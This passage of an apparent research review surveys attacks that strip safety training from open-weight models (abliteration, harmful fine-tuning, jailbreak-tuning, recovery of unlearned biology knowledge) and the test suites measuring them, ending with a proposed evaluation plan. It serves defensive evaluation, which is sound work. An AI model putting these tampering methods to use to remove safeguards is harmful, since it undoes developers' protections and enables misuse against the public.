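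It is harder to reconcile with an earlier experiment on models from the same project. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) applied one simple form of abliteration to six versions that used different parts of the recipe, and to four ordinary models. The version with the full recipe still refused most of the 50 harmful requests afterwards. A version with the rewritten text but no refusal examples refused the most requests before the edit but complied with many of them afterwards. Agnihotri and colleagues take this as evidence that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the safety signal more widely, which makes it harder to remove with a single edit.

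The edit may also have been weak. Agnihotri and colleagues used identical settings for each model, and Qwen3, which had no special protection, lost none of its refusals either. An attacker would have kept adjusting the edit until it worked, or at least tried for much longer before giving up. They also tested only 50 harmful requests per model, so I would put more weight on the workshop's warning than on the apparent robustness. However, the two studies used different attacks and may both be right about what they tested.

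Newer models don't reliably resist abliteration either. Young tested five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release, on 972 harmful requests. After direction-based edits, the newer release kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. With a variant that optimizes the edit instead of looking for a direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Each result for that variant comes from a single run, and some of the direction-based results changed with the source of the test requests.

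### Training against abliteration

A developer can respond by including the new attack in the defence's training. Kuo and colleagues do this with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which abliterates a copy of the model during training and then updates the original so that the abliterated copy gets worse at producing harmful answers. They summarize the benefit as a 10% to 20% reduction in the success of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined, but some reductions were larger. On a small Gemma model, ART lowered abliteration's success from 93% to 49% on its own, from 80% to 64% with SEAM, and from 76% to 55% with TAR.

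They also compared abliteration with a fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fine-tuning data consisted of 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR alone did little against abliteration. Together they helped against both, but two thirds of harmful requests still succeeded under abliteration. ART can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Used alone on the Gemma model, it raised the share of these refused from 0% to 11%.

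TAR's 83% in this table corresponds to the 26% reported earlier for abliteration on BeaverTails. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge model and a held-out set of requests here, and either change could explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, TAR's apparent resistance to abliteration was much less stable than the first figure suggested.

Kuo and colleagues tested ART against the kind of abliteration it had trained on, a limitation it shares with any defence that rehearses an attack. Young lists other defences with impressive results against direction-based edits, including one that cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. He warns that such defences may become less useful if attackers stop looking for a direction.

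Defences that rely on a model's ignorance need a different test. Removing a model's refusals can't reveal something it never learned, so surviving abliteration is only weak evidence that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are robust. The tester has to find out whether an attacker could teach the model the missing material or supply it in the prompt. Abliteration is still a useful first step because it produces the refusal-free model this test needs with little compute.

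### Compliance is not the same as help

Kuo's judge classified exchanges as harmful or not. It did not assess whether the answers were correct or would help anyone carry out a crime. Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Attacks that use prompts show a similar gap. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured it by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then getting past the refusals. Accuracy fell by up to 91%, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss is smaller in more capable models, so developers shouldn't rely on that loss for protection.

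Abliteration may reduce accuracy even less, since the MMLU scores in Kuo's experiment barely changed. But MMLU tests general knowledge, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. To show that an abliterated model would give a wrongdoer real help, a tester would have to measure the model's performance on the dangerous task itself and compare that with what the person could do without the model.

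## What have broad test suites found?

Most of the experiments so far attacked a few defences in a few ways, and each team chose its own models and measures. Since 2025, researchers have built suites that run many attacks on many models under the same rules. The largest cover refusals in language models, the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, and image classifiers designed to work on only one kind of image.

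### Nine attacks on 21 models

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, tests refusals. It covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have only gone through pretraining, and others are chat models made from them. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a published defence: TAR, CRL, circuit breaking, latent adversarial training or ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training.

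Two of the nine attacks represent accidents and fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, one with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights. Three more fine-tune it on harmful requests and answers. One of these uses LoRA, another updates all the weights, and the third uses a French translation of the data. Another three use jailbreak-tuning, which adds a cue to every harmful training example. The cue is modelled on tricks that get past refusals in ordinary prompts, and may be a trigger phrase (backdoor), a framing that sets helpfulness against caution (competing objectives) or a remark about style (style modulation). The last attack leaves the weights unchanged and perturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

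Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, using a search program to choose the settings. The trials used 16 to 1,024 training steps and learning rates across a thousandfold range. Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful trial within their 10% utility bound.

This procedure probably understates the worst case a little. The researchers applied the utility bound only after the program had searched for harmfulness, so the program may have wasted trials on settings that ruined the model. The bound is also somewhat noisy because they measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions. At a score of 45%, the standard error is about 2 points, and the largest drop allowed is 4.5 points.

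Even so, every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The table shows the average over all 21 models for six of the attacks.

| Attack | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.81 |
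| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

The competing-objectives attack was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models, but its average lead over plain harmful fine-tuning was only 0.02. A tester limited to one attack could reasonably choose any of the top three, but would miss the strongest attack on some models.

The attack on the prompt's internal representation had comparatively little effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Hossain and colleagues searched for configurations for every other attack, but ran this one with a single configuration from earlier work because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. Its lower scores therefore don't show that such attacks are weaker than fine-tuning.

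A side experiment varied the LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding more optimizers to the search didn't help, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. The amount of data therefore seems to matter more than the choice of optimizer.

They also ran 30-trial searches on two larger models and found that size alone gave no protection in these tests. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning on 64 examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. The competing-objectives attack brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, about the same as Qwen3-8B.

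The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports Hossain's conclusion that current defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. The evidence supports this, but "leading" is a generous description of the models tested. None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion parameters, and both models in the extra check are far smaller than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

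### When harm comes from a broken model

The utility bound lets Hossain and colleagues exclude badly damaged models, such as the version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. (Guessing would give about 10%, because the questions have ten possible answers.) When the bound was loosened from a 10% loss to a 20% loss, harm scores rose, and they increased most for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. So two researchers could run the same attack on the same model and report different worst cases if they set different bounds.

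MMLU-Pro scores are a fair proxy for most other abilities. Hossain and colleagues compared several benchmarks on 48 combinations of model and attack. In the 28 cases where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% between 79% and 89% of the time. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so an attacked model that stays within the bound may have lost the skills that matter most for misuse in biology.

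### Base models and chat models

After an attack, safety-trained Qwen3 was less harmful than its base model, as one would expect, but safety-trained Llama 3 was more harmful than its base model. The table gives the average harm score over the malicious attacks. These scores come from a small grading model that Hossain and colleagues ran to check their main grader, a larger language model. The main grader gave higher scores but the same pattern.

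| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The separate parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain the Llama results. After the attacks, the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B refused equally often, about 10% of the time, but the chat version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing. The difference was larger at 1 billion parameters, where the base model seems to have been poor at answering anything. Before any attack, it continued the user's text instead of replying in nine of ten responses checked by hand. Meta's instruction tuning made the model better at answering questions, and it kept that skill after the attacks removed its refusals.

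The Qwen3 chat models gave worse harmful answers than their base versions, and the smaller ones also refused a little more often. Hossain and colleagues don't know why the two families differ, and Qwen's developers haven't published enough about their safety training to explain it. At 8 billion parameters the gaps are only 0.03 in either direction.

Small models can look safer just because their answers are vaguer. For example, with the main grader, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but their refusal rates were nearly the same (12% and 10%).

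### Defences under weak and strong attacks

Of the five defended models, only the TAR model had a noticeably lower worst case, 0.12 below the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After malicious attacks it still refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any attack it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of this loss came from not giving answers in the requested format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%.

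CRL helped only against harmless fine-tuning. In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, Hossain and colleagues had called it a leading defence, referring to it as Triplet. They dropped that claim from the published version.

Hossain and colleagues also re-implemented seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A re-implemented defence can fail because of mistakes in the new code, so they first tested most of their versions against easier attacks. Booster, for example, cut the harm score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. RSN-Tune, which retrains a small set of neurons linked to safety, showed no benefit even with its developers' code.

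None of the seven defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

CTRL, which rewrites training data, and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that protects selected layers, did worse. They lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. These cases also expose a gap in the utility bound. A defended model that starts below the level of guessing has almost no measured ability left to lose, so the bound can't rule out a useless attacked model. (The damage may not be CTRL's fault, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the score just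 as badly.)

Several of these defences had done well in their developers' tests, but Hossain and colleagues suspected that those tests used weaker attackers. To check, they designed a weak and a strong version of a LoRA attack. The weak version ran for at most 64 steps on a dataset that was 2% harmful, so at 16 examples per step the model would see about 20 harmful examples. The strong version used only harmful data and could run for 1,024 steps.

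They designed the test to favour the defences against the weak attack. For each undefended model, they searched for the weak attack's best settings, then tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR to resist that attack. Both attackers then searched again for settings that worked on the tuned models.

| Tuned defence and model | Harm score, weak attack | Harm score, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
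| Booster on Qwen3-8B | Fell from 0.56 to 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | Fell from 0.56 to 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| Simplified TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fell from 0.39 to 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

In the first row, the same defended model looks almost perfectly safe or completely unprotected, depending on the attacker. Undefended Qwen3-8B had reached 0.81 under harmful LoRA fine-tuning, so Booster gave no protection against the strong attack. Every other configuration in the comparison, tuned or untuned, also scored at least 0.82 under that attack.

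A fine-tuning service that screens its customers' data and limits their training might face something like the weak attack, and 0.07 would then be a good result. The service would still have to test its own model, because the same defence worked much less well on Llama-3-8B. For open weights, the figure is irrelevant because the attacker can use more harmful data.

Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences only against the weak attack. Tuning them against the strong attack might produce better protection. However, when Li and colleagues trained image defences against the higher learning rate that had broken them, the defences got worse.

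### Unlearning that one step can undo

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) concentrated on unlearning, a way to make models safer other than training them to refuse. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. A TAR model from its developers brought the total to 65. They also tested nine ready-made chat models derived from the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything.

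Their suite has eleven attacks. Five change only the prompt, by automated search or by hand. The other six tamper with the model. Two disturb its activations, one deletes 15% of its weights, one fine-tunes it on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tune it on biology papers, with LoRA or on all the weights. (For the refusal models, the last two used harmful requests and answers.)

A model can score badly on biology because the unlearning worked or because it broke the model, so Che and colleagues combined both effects in one score:

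unlearning score = (drop in WMDP − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP − chance)

WMDP stands for accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. General ability is a weighted average of three benchmarks, with half the weight on MT-Bench, which grades written answers. For RMU, WMDP accuracy fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06, a difference of 0.38. The original WMDP accuracy of 0.70 was 0.45 above chance, so the score is 0.38 / 0.45, or 0.84, where a perfect method would score 1.

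The table shows the best version from each method. The two attack columns give the highest accuracy that any prompt or any tampering attack achieved.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
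| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering raised accuracy by 40 points after circuit breaking, while prompts raised it by only two, so someone who tested only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The highest unlearning scores are also a poor guide to resistance. ELM scored 0.95, but its unlearning failed completely under attack.

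Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, and it needed very little training. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning runs took at most 16 steps, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The examples came from biology papers in the set that unlearning was supposed to leave alone, so most of the hazardous knowledge must still have been in the model, as in the retests of TAR.

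TAR was the only method that resisted, but its MT-Bench score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Che and colleagues found that the TAR models often struggled to write fluently. Their attacks may also have been too short to test TAR properly, since a longer attack by Qi and colleagues had succeeded.

### Can one attack stand in for another?

Che and colleagues compared how much each attack raised WMDP accuracy across the 65 models to see whether the success of one attack predicted the success of the rest. If it did, a tester could run a single attack that needs little compute and skip the others.

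Models that were vulnerable to one prompt attack were usually vulnerable to the others, with correlations between these attacks ranging from 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations involving tampering attacks were generally weaker and more varied. Even LoRA and full fine-tuning correlated less with each other than the prompt attacks did with disturbances to the activations. Harmless fine-tuning and deleting weights behaved more like the simpler prompt attacks than like fine-tuning on biology.

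Che and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying scales that reproduce most of the variation in their results. Three scales accounted for 89% of the variation across the eleven attacks. This suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses, and that the suite contains far fewer than eleven independent tests.

This probably overstates how predictable attacks are. The 65 models all come from one Llama model, and most belong to groups of eight saved during the same training run, so they represent about eight different defences. For the refusal models, three scales explained 96% of the variation, but nine models can produce at most eight scales.

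Fine-tuning is more useful as an upper estimate of what prompt attacks can recover than as a prediction of what they will recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning raised accuracy at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. So if fine-tuning fails to bring back the knowledge, these kinds of prompt attack will probably fail too. This isn't guaranteed, because the private attack beat fine-tuning on five models, and a stronger one might do so on more.

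Che and colleagues also found that tampering attacks helped predict how successful the worst prompt attack would be on models from a held-out unlearning method. Predictions from both prompt and tampering attacks explained 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation than predictions from prompt attacks alone. Adding tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of prompt attacks' average success, for which other prompt attacks were enough.

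The predictions held up less well on the institute's own set of questions about hazardous biology. After the researchers controlled for the model's ordinary WMDP score, success on WMDP was mostly a weak predictor of success on those questions. A tester concerned with a particular danger therefore can't rely on attack results from another benchmark, even one on the same subject.

Fine-tuning again beat the best prompt attack on eight of the nine refusal models. The exception was the model that already complied. But nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack.

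### Classifiers that work on only one kind of image

Non-transferable learning is a related kind of defence for image classifiers. The developer wants a network to work on permitted images and fail on blocked ones, for instance so that customers can use it only on the data they have paid for. The basic method minimizes

L_permitted − λ × L_blocked,

where each L is the classifier's error on one kind of image and λ sets the balance. An attacker tries to restore accuracy on the blocked images.

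*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) introduced NTLBench, a suite of five defences and fifteen attacks for testing such classifiers. The attacks differ mainly in the attacker's data. Five fine-tune the network on permitted images, four on blocked images with their labels, and six on blocked images without labels. The suite supports nine groups of datasets and more than 40,000 experimental configurations, but the published attack results cover only one network and one pair of photo collections, CIFAR (permitted) and STL (blocked). Each attacker had a tenth as much data as the developer.

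The table gives accuracy on blocked images. Each attack column shows the best result from any attack of that kind. An ordinary network trained only on the permitted images scored 65.7%.

| Defence | Before attack | Permitted images, ordinary fine-tuning | Permitted images, TransNTL | Blocked images with labels | Blocked images without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 10.0% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
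| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 10.9% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 16.2% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 38.1% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 11.4% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on permitted images barely weakened four of the five defences. Earlier researchers had found the same with up to 30% of the permitted data and taken it as a sign of robustness. TransNTL also uses permitted images, but it exploits the fact that the defences make networks do badly on slightly distorted versions of those images. It trains the networks to treat distorted and clean images alike, which also restores much of their accuracy on blocked images.

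More informative data didn't always make an attack stronger. One attack fine-tuned all the weights of the CUTI-domain network on labelled examples of exactly the images the developer wanted to block. Afterwards, the network's accuracy was 8.8% on blocked images and 10.1% on permitted ones. The attack had ruined the classifier for both kinds of image, but a tester who looked only at the blocked ones would have recorded a success for the defence. The defence or an unsuitable learning rate may have caused the collapse, and finding out which would require a search over settings.

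SOPHON's results are the most surprising, because it was least resistant to fine-tuning on blocked images, the attack its developers simulated when training it. But Hong and colleagues trained each network for at most 50 passes over the data and note that SOPHON needs an extremely large number, so the test may not have been fair to it. They also don't report what the same attacks do to an ordinary network, so readers can't calculate how much protection any of the defences gave.

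NTLBench covers only attackers who can retrain the network. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) considers attackers who alter the images they submit because they can't retrain it.

### What the suites cover

| | TamperBench | Che and colleagues | NTLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection tested | Refusals | Unlearning and refusals | Limits on which images a classifier handles |
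| Attacks | 9 | 11, plus a private one for each kind of protection | 15 |
| Longest fine-tuning attack | 1,024 steps | 50 steps | 50 passes |
| Prompt attacks | None | 5 | None |
| Search for attack settings | 40 trials for most attacks | A few fixed settings | None reported |

For nearly every defence, some attack restored much of the behaviour the developer had tried to remove, and often a milder attack in the same suite had barely worked. Hossain and colleagues and Che and colleagues both found that TAR, the language-model defence that resisted best, had also badly damaged the model. No attack was always the strongest, and the results of different attacks correlated too unevenly for a tester to infer the worst case from one attack.

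Both suites are large but incomplete. Che and colleagues' attacks were short, so their failures against TAR are weak evidence that TAR is robust. Hossain and colleagues didn't check whether the results of tampering attacks could predict those of prompt attacks. Both suites reported only the outcome of each attack, whereas TamperTest, by Dahlgren and Muhamed, tracks safety and ability throughout training. Neither suite included abliteration or reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's team used to attack gpt-oss.

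They also left out models that never learned the hazardous material. Hossain and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Che and colleagues applied unlearning only to models that already had the knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, have therefore not been tested against either set of attacks.

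## What should a broader test suite contain?

The suites by Hossain and colleagues and by Che and colleagues leave out rescaled starting weights and long fine-tuning runs, as well as abliteration and reinforcement learning. A developer could fill most of these gaps by combining attacks that researchers have already tried separately. The table shows one such combination, with eight parts. It is a proposal based on the published experiments, not an established standard, and none of the published suites contains all eight.

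| Adversary | Access | Failure it can expose | Budget | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Features only | The harmful task is still easy to learn from the frozen features | Minutes, solving for the best weights directly | Attacks that change the network; whether the model refuses |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Honest users lose the safety training by accident, or can't teach the model new tasks | Several everyday tasks at ordinary settings, then a search | Deliberate attacks |
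| Harmful LoRA and full fine-tuning | Weights | The defence works only at certain settings | 40 trials each, up to about 1,000 steps | Other data and longer runs |
| Changed data and starting weights | Weights | Protection depends on the developer's examples or on the exact released weights | 40 trials per change, then the strongest changes together | Changes that nobody thought of |
| Long training | Weights | The defence only delays the harm | Until harm matches the undefended model, ability collapses or the budget runs out | Attacks that need a different method |
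| Training-free attacks | Weights and activations | The harmful ability is intact behind the refusals | Dozens of edits, with and without prefilling | Knowledge the model never had |
| Held-out attack | Weights | The developer has fitted the defence to the known attacks | Same as the strongest known attack | Weaknesses that this one attack doesn't touch |
| Adaptive attack by an outside team | Weights, code and a full description of the defence | Weaknesses peculiar to this defence | Several weeks and a stated amount of compute | Whatever the team lacks the skill or time to find |

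The rows run roughly from attacks that need few resources to attacks that need many. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also recommends starting with tests that need few resources. If a model fails an easy task related to a danger, the developer has some evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability and may not need a more demanding test. When testing a defence, however, the tester can stop early only if an attack succeeds, and has to try the next one if it fails.

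Which rows are suitable depends on the defence. A probe is a useful screen when the developer claims to have removed information or made a task hard to learn from the model's features. It is of little use for testing refusal training, which deliberately leaves the information in place. A model that never learned the dangerous material needs to be tested with attacks that supply it, both in the training data and in the prompt. Reinforcement learning would make a good held-out attack on most current defences, because their developers built and tested them against supervised fine-tuning.

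### Controls

Each attack should also run on the undefended model, because an attack that barely works there can't test a defence. This was a problem in one of Li and colleagues' classifier experiments, which tested CLAMP on photos of 196 kinds of vehicle. The original attack brought the undefended classifier to an average accuracy of only 5.27%. At that level, a difference of half a percentage point changes the SGR by more than 9.

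When Li and colleagues changed the learning rate, rescaled the weights or altered the images for the defended model, they did the same for the undefended one. This isolates the defence's effect on one particular attack. But an attacker would look for the settings that work best on the model they have, so testers should also search for the best attack settings for each model separately and compare the two worst cases.

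The search has to cover a wide enough range of learning rates. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends starting with a rate too low for the model to learn anything and going up to one high enough to ruin its general ability. If every attack in that range fails, the tester can at least rule out a badly chosen learning rate as the reason. The search program should also apply the utility bound while it runs, whereas Hossain's team applied it only afterwards.

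A broader test suite should also include a search for good defence settings. Hossain and colleagues first ran their re-implemented defences with the settings from the original papers. When they later tuned two of them, the defences did less damage to general ability in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points before tuning and 8 points after. A tester who uses only the default settings may reject a defence that its developer could have improved.

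The tester should measure how much the defence lowers the model's capability before any attack, and reject a defence that exceeds a limit set in advance. Without that limit, the utility bound fails whichever starting score is used. Hossain's TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, so with a 10% bound measured from that score, an attacked model that scored 16.2% would meet the bound despite being of little use. Measuring from the undefended model's 45% would require 40.5%, which the TAR model couldn't reach even before an attack, so the defence would pass only because it had damaged the model. With a strict limit on the initial loss, the two starting scores are close together and it hardly matters which one the tester uses.

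A defence can harm more than a model's general knowledge. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also recommends checking whether the defence has made the model more biased or easier to trick with prompts. The model also has to work as released, before any fine-tuning. T-Vaccine's developers measured its usefulness only after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that it may never have been meant to work well before that. When they tested T-Vaccine models as released, the models often copied an example from the prompt instead of answering the question.

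To check that honest users can still fine-tune the model, the tester needs tasks that the model does badly at first. If the model can already do the task, a defence that blocks all learning will look harmless. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests using tasks such as turning text into structured data, and comparing how many steps the defended and undefended models need to learn them. Suppose the undefended model improves from 30% to 70% in 500 steps. A defended model passes if it reaches 69% in 520 steps, but not if it is still at 45%. The tester can then put harmful requests to the same fine-tuned models, so that the same runs measure both learning and accidental loss of safety.

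The suite should also repeat each attack with different random seeds. In the retests of RepNoise, changing the order of the training examples was enough to change whether an attack succeeded. Testers should publish the result of every run as well as the average, since an attacker will keep the best one.

### Scoring errors

A small benefit from a defence can depend on the choice of judge. Hossain and colleagues graded the same attacked models with a general-purpose language model and with a smaller model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT scores. The table shows the average harm score after malicious attacks.

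| Model | General judge | Small trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |

CRL has no effect according to one judge and a modest effect according to the other. The scores alone don't show which judge is right, so people would have to rate a sample of the answers, preferably including those on which the judges disagree most.

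Even a judge that is equally unreliable on both models distorts the comparison. Suppose it wrongly labels 10% of harmless answers harmful and 10% of harmful answers harmless. If the true share of harmful answers is p, the judge reports

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p.

If a judge mislabels 10% of answers in each direction, true shares of 60% for the undefended model and 20% for the defended one become 58% and 26%, so the measured gap is 32 points instead of 40. A judge whose error rate differs between the models is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists. The error rates could easily differ when a defence changes the style of a model's answers.

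The tester also has to choose what to ask the models. Hossain's team compared StrongREJECT with three other safety benchmarks. After attacks, changes in the other benchmarks' scores correlated with changes in the StrongREJECT score at only 0.54 to 0.71. A defence against one kind of harm therefore needs to be tested on that harm. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* similarly favours measures that other researchers have validated for a particular subject over general measures of harmfulness.

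A single harm score can also hide the reason for a result. A model that refuses half the requests and scores 0.9 on the rest averages 0.45, and so does a model that never refuses but scores 0.45 on every answer. An attacker with more time might make the first model much more harmful by removing its remaining refusals, but making the second more harmful would require improving its ability. Testers should report refusals and answer quality separately, and also test the dangerous skill itself on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

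Answer format causes errors in the ability scores. The program that graded MMLU-Pro for Hossain's team looked for the letter of the chosen option. The TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its responses, often writing out the option's text instead, while the undefended model always gave one. For the other models, the program agreed with a language-model judge 98.4% of the time. Checking the program only on those models would not have revealed that it was unreliable for TAR, the one defence that seemed to resist the attacks.

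A low score is more convincing if it persists after the prompt format changes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CTRL kept repeating an answer from one of the examples in its prompt, which could have been a quirk of prompts with examples. But it still scored only 8% after the researchers removed the examples. Reading some of the output also helps. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models, before and after LoRA attacks, and sorted them into types such as refusals, incoherent text and empty responses. This takes an hour or two and can catch problems that don't show up in an average.

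### A plan for one 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer wants to release an 8-billion-parameter chat model with a defence that protects its refusals. The main part of the test could use six attacks:

- harmless fine-tuning on everyday tasks
- harmful LoRA fine-tuning
- harmful full fine-tuning
- LoRA with harmful data from a different source
- LoRA from rescaled starting weights
- abliteration with prefilling

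Running 40 trials of each of the six attacks on both the defended and undefended versions takes 6 × 40 × 2 = 480 runs. Each abliteration run is one edited model that answers all the test requests, so the result can't combine successes from different models. From each set of 40, the tester picks the most harmful model within the utility bound. Repeating the 12 selected runs with three new seeds each adds 36 runs, for a total of 516.

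The winners' scores are probably too high. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 400 requests has a standard error of 0.4 / √400 = 0.02. Now suppose that all 40 trials produced equally harmful models and that each measured score carries independent, normally distributed noise of this size. The highest of 40 such scores is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner looks

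2.16 × 0.02 ≈ 0.043

too harmful. If the developer's limit is 0.30 and the winner scores 0.33, its true score may be below the limit. The tester should therefore score the saved winner again on requests that played no part in the search.

This is close to the largest bias to expect with noise of 0.02. In a real search, most trials are clearly worse than the winner and are unlikely to beat it by chance. Trials that use the same requests also share some of their noise, which reduces the bias further.

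The fresh requests and the new seeds correct for different things. If a model scored well only because the first requests happened to suit it, the fresh requests will show that it isn't really more harmful. But if a lucky seed produced a model that really is more harmful, an attacker can keep it, so a failed repeat is no reason to discard the original winner. The new seeds only show how often the attack works. Three repeats are not many for this, because an attack that succeeds one time in five has a 51% chance of failing all three times.

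Cost is an obvious objection to a test this large. At the price of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, about $100 for 10,000 steps, 516 runs of 1,000 steps would cost a little over $5,000. This probably overestimates the cost of training, since abliteration involves none and many trials would be shorter, but it leaves out the cost of having the models write 206,400 answers and the judge grade them. The total training time is about 11% of what O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain one of their models. That is a considerable expense for a university group, but a company that trains a commercial model can more easily afford it.

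The tester can save money by starting with harmful LoRA fine-tuning, which takes 80 runs and costs about $800. If the defence fails there, it has failed for open weights, and the other attacks are useful only for working out why. If it survives all six attacks, the tester can run the two strongest for 10,000 steps on both versions for about $400. The staff who write and check the code will probably cost more than the computing.

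### Attacks the developer has not seen

Another objection is that developers will train their defences against any suite that becomes popular. Scores would then rise without the models becoming much safer. This is a real risk, though training against a wide range of attacks is also a sensible way to build a better defence. Testers need to check whether the improvement extends to attacks outside the suite.

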